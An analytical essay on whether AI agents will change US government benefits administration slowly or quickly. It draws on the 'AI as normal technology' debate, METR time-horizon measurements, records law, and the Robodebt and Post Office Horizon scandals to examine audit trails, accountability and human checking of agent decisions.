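The best-known case for learning from history is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions determine how fast a technology changes society. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They expect the largest effects to take decades.

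In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the first step.

Change is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, because nobody can let software learn by making thousands of real ones. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of cautious development. Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. A benefits officer may know that one local employer always dates its payslips a month late, but an agent that reads only the files would not.

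Chatbots have spread at record speed, which could mean that AI agents won't follow this history. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give millions of people a new feature overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Counts of federal employees with chatbots are similarly weak evidence that the work has changed. Vinsel agrees in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), and told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in an almost boringly normal way.

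Government offices are good additional evidence for this view because Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the electrification of factories, which is a separate case. Departments bought typewriters fairly quickly but took decades to give up press copies.

Records law gives another reason to expect continuity, because it covers every format. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that when AI helps to produce an email or a report, "the fact that AI was used is secondary." On this reading, a refusal letter written by an AI agent is a record like any other letter. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) goes further and argues that bureaucracies would still need people even with artificial general intelligence.

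People who hold the slow view do not claim that existing arrangements are good enough. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls institutions a source of stability but says they need serious reforms.

### How fast agents are improving

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. Models then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts.

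The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The Department of Homeland Security waited almost fifteen months for approval of its schedule for executive records. At METR's rate, the horizon would double four times in that period, a sixteenfold increase. An agency could therefore describe its agents' records accurately in a draft schedule, and that description could be out of date before the schedule was approved.

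*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

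Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Early growth in the horizon may have overstated progress, but this is less of a problem for recent growth, which involves much longer tasks.

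AI also seems to perform less well on work inside companies than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on tasks that their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google.

For a benefits office, the success rate matters more than the length of the task. An ordinary claim probably takes a trained official a few hours at most, well within the best agent's time horizon. But an office that decided 10,000 claims a month at an 80% success rate would get 2,000 wrong.

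Models are also weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a benefits claim, an agent can compare a date of birth with a certificate, but deciding whether a grieving man had a good reason for missing a deadline takes judgment.

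### A benefits claim from receipt to decision

Suppose a US federal agency pays a survivor's pension to people whose income is below a limit. It hires an AI company to supply an agent that runs on the company's servers. An official approves the agent's decisions. A widower applies in March.

| What happens | Main record | Who captures it | Schedule | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
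| He files a claim with payslips | The form and attachments | The agency's case system | The agency's own schedule for claim files | The claims office |
| The agent summarises his papers | The summary | Nobody, unless the agency has the agent save it | Intermediary records, which an agency may destroy once the next record exists | Unclear |
| It looks up his earnings in a tax database | The query and the result | The database's log, and the case system if the agent saves the result | System access records for the log, claim file for the result | The database's owner for bad data, nobody obvious for a wrong match |
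| It emails him a question | The email and his reply | The agency's email system | Claim file, or up to seven years under Capstone | The claims office |
| It works out his income and recommends refusal | The reasoning, the agent's instructions and the model version | Perhaps only the AI company | Claim file, if the agency saves it there | The approving official, at least on paper |
| It sends the refusal | The approval and the letter | The case system | The agency's own schedule for claim files | The approving official |

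The old institutions work well for the start and end of this process. The claim and the refusal letter are records no matter who wrote them, and the case system saves both automatically. The email is preserved as long as the agency runs the agent's account. If the widower appeals, another official can open the payslips and decide again, so he may well get his pension even if nobody learns what went wrong.

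An agent can make a mistake in an intermediate step. Suppose it reads a single payment of back pay on a payslip as a regular monthly wage. Its summary then contains the wrong income, and every later step follows correctly from that figure. Letting agencies destroy intermediary records is reasonable for human drafts, partly because a supervisor can ask the author about them. With an agent, the summary may be the only place where anyone could see the mistake.

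As Ainsworth's index cards suggest, the agency could easily remedy this by having the agent cite a document and page number for every figure in its summary and the letter. An appeals officer could then find the back pay in a minute.

### When the audit trail is the only evidence

The agent's recommendation is a harder case, because the evidence of how the agent reached it may exist only in a log on the company's servers. Under the National Archives' memorandum on AI, a log that stays on those servers is not necessarily a record, although the office's reliance on the agent counts towards making the log one.

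An agency lawyer could argue that the material an AI agent creates is a record, because the memorandum counts material that contractors create on the agency's behalf as "made" by the agency. A company that processes claims under contract seems to fit that description better than a public chatbot. The National Archives leaves the decision to each agency, so two agencies could buy the same agent and keep very different evidence.

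Suppose this agency takes the narrow view, and the company deletes the log before the widower appeals. The letter survives, but it contains a wrong figure with no explanation.

Existing law gives some protection to someone whose request an agency refuses. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1943, American courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so the agency cannot defend the decision in court with new reasons. An agency that cannot explain a refusal may have to reconsider it.

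People who do not appeal have no such protection. When a caseworker misreads back pay, her supervisor can pull her files and correct them. An agent might make the same mistake in every claim with back pay, and the agency would need the summaries and logs to find the affected claims quickly. Without these, it would have to reread every refused claim.

The law does not prevent an agency from keeping the evidence. The memorandum includes an example to follow, in which an agency requires its information staff to save in each request's file the prompts they used to search for records, because a court may later want to know how they searched. An agency could write the same rule for claims and require the company by contract to hand over its logs. This would use more storage and create another collection of sensitive personal data, but claim files already take up storage and contain such data.

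Responsibility for errors is also uneven. By law, an official who certifies an improper federal payment may have to repay it personally. An official who wrongly refuses a payment has no such liability, so officials have more reason to check the claims that the agent recommends paying than those it recommends refusing. An official who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

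### Robodebt

Automated decision systems may be a better precedent for AI agents than typewriters or email, because they also produce decisions about people. One of the worst was Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

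Welfare recipients in Australia reported their earnings every fortnight. The government compared these reports with yearly income figures from the tax office and asked recipients to explain any mismatch. If a recipient gave no satisfactory evidence, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then lost the job and claimed them for the other half. The year's earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all, although the student earned nothing in those fortnights. Averaging works for people with steady wages, but people on welfare often have irregular ones.

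*Robodebt*, a page by the Australian political party The Greens, reports that at the scheme's peak in 2017 the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. Officials had suggested the scheme would save A$1.5 billion. After refunds and other expenses, it cost the government a net A$565 million, according to the same page.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Albanese noted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. People inside government knew from the beginning that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law, according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. So the software did what its designers intended. Good records did not stop the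 scheme, but written legal advice from 2014 survived and helped the commission show what officials had known.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says the commission regarded removing people from the process as a key factor in the harm. Caseworkers who checked discrepancies by hand could contact an employer or notice that someone had worked for only part of the year. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also wanted a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

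Outside scrutiny helped much less here than in the email and e-discovery cases. Australia already had an ombudsman and an information commissioner, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission's report contains damning comments about both. Another watchdog will help only if it can see the calculations and has staff willing to challenge a minister's policy.

An agent might have avoided the averaging error, because it could easily have read payslips and asked employers for dates. But the people who ran Robodebt wanted savings and had advice that their method was unlawful. With the same instructions, a capable agent could have demanded the same money in better-written letters.

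### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, into its branches in the late 1990s. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent contractors, had to cover any shortfall themselves. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster of taking it.

From 1999 to 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's new software, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There had been only 90 convictions in the previous eleven years, so the yearly rate rose roughly sevenfold. The Post Office could have taken the rise as a sign that the software was faulty. An act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

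Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published his first findings in July 2025. He concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then repealed this rule (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government,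 *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

A sub-postmaster could hardly produce that evidence, because Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs. The Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the Post Office had prosecuted many people without obtaining those logs. The widower's AI company is in much the same position as Fujitsu. If its record shows that he never answered the agent's question, he may need the company's log to prove he did.

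The old rule had drawbacks too. Courts constantly use computer evidence, from breath tests to phone records, and the ministry worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases. Any reform would therefore cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device only captures or records, according to *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* from EWI, a body for expert witnesses.

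An agent's log may contain both recordings and the agent's own conclusions. The time an email arrived is a recording, while the conclusion that the email did not answer the question is the agent's own product. Someone applying the reform to an agent would have to separate the two line by line.

Researchers at PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British project on AI in criminal justice, want the prosecution and software developers to have to prove that a system is reliable. They also want prosecutors to treat errors in probabilistic systems as evidence that could help the accused. Their approach seems fairer than the current rule, because the party with the logs would have to produce them. A benefits agency could adopt the same principle for appeals without waiting for Parliament or Congress.

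Horizon kept good records by the standards used for email. It captured every transaction automatically, and the Post Office could find the figures years later. But the figures were wrong, and the good recordkeeping probably made them more convincing.

### Moving discretion from officials to designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, anticipated part of this. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) describes how computers had changed large agencies, using the Dutch student grants system and traffic fines as examples.

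In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and has some freedom to decide the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types the details into a program that largely determines the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the staff who remain mostly build the system or help people who have trouble with it.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that in this last arrangement, discretion passes to the people who turn the law into software. Applicants no longer have to fear an official's bad mood, but a designer's choice affects all of them, and there may be no law on who supervises the designers. Bovens and Zouridis therefore looked for new ways to bring system designers under legal control and to protect people with unusual circumstances.

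They also thought that computers had made the application of the law almost perfect. Robodebt is a counterexample, since the system consistently applied an unlawful formula. But their main argument fits the scheme well, because no caseworker made the decision to average incomes, which harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

Agents fit this history less well. Robodebt's designers could say exactly how its formula would treat a student with half a year's wages. The designer of the widower's agent writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model interprets them for each case, so the designer cannot say in advance how the agent will treat back pay. The agent therefore has something like the discretion of a street-level official, but nobody can call it in to explain its decisions.

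The responsible person would then have to be whoever chose the model, wrote the instructions and accepted the test results. Britain's rules for analytical models already assign similar tasks to named people. The agency would also have to repeat the tests whenever the AI company replaces the model, which happens far more often than Parliament amends a benefit.

### Can better AI overcome slow institutions?

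Forecasters who expect rapid change think that AI will soon speed up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a company will probably have a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless it deliberately slows down. The term means roughly that the company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and on METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

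Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor paid so little attention to the possibility that AI will learn to improve itself. They reply in their guide that the main limits on AI are outside the AI systems, so better technical design would not remove them. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs.

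Evidence about AI laboratories does not settle this question for government. Even with a superhuman agent, a pension agency might need a law before the agent could refuse claims on its own, or months of negotiation before the agent could read another department's data. Rules and habits were also the main reason offices were slow to adopt carbon paper.

But Robodebt is a serious problem for the view that adoption will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be especially cautious where errors do serious harm, and deciding who owes money to the state is that kind of work. Yet the Australian government went from starting the scheme to sending 20,000 notices a week in about two years, despite poor legal and practical preparation and technology far cruder than today's agents. It had promised savings, and the people harmed by mistakes were not the ones who chose the system.

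Defenders of the slow view can reply that the scheme collapsed, and that courts, campaigners and a Royal Commission eventually dealt with it. But this took years, and the history of press copies would not have led anyone to expect an agency to move too fast.

### Is gradual change the same as familiar change?

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. It argues that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with past technologies, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion does not follow from their evidence about speed.

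The objection is logically sound. Agencies could take thirty years to adopt agents, as they did with email, and still end up with something that no retention schedule or appeals system was designed for. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their guide presents their thesis as a causal claim that harms and benefits come from using AI rather than from inventing it, so people have many chances to intervene along the way.

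The two positions are closer on office work than their titles suggest. The history of typewriters and email is useful for predicting that offices will buy agents before they change their procedures. It is much less useful for understanding wrong decisions, for which Robodebt and Horizon are closer precedents. But both systems followed fixed rules, so neither shows how an agency would notice a model that treats similar claims differently.

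### Can people keep checking the work?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of advanced AI, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling it. They don't think this control requires a scientific breakthrough or is particularly hard.

Archivists' experience is less encouraging. They have kept control over the release of White House emails, but the National Archives has opened less than 1% of those it holds. A major reason is that archivists check by hand for personal details and other protected information, according to Baron and Wilczek. The National Archives restricts records with personal information for 75 years, so by default the public will have to wait until 2084 for full access to the emails of George W. Bush's administration.

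Agencies that use AI agents would face a similar choice. They would save little time if officials had to read every file behind every recommendation. If officials only glanced at the recommendations, their approval would protect the agency more than the claimant. An official who approves 200 claims a day is unlikely to catch more errors than the spreadsheet inspectors did.

An agency could still control an AI agent without reading everything. It could check a random sample of refused claims, as lawyers do with the documents their software rejects, and publish the error rate. It could also limit the agent's powers, for example by letting it pay clear claims by itself but sending every proposed refusal to an official with time to open the file.

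That arrangement would have caught the widower's back pay. It would also have ruined the business case for Robodebt, which depended on raising debts without paying people to check them. An agency that expects most of its savings to come from refusals has a strong reason to reject the arrangement, and neither side in the argument about AI's speed has shown what would persuade it to accept.
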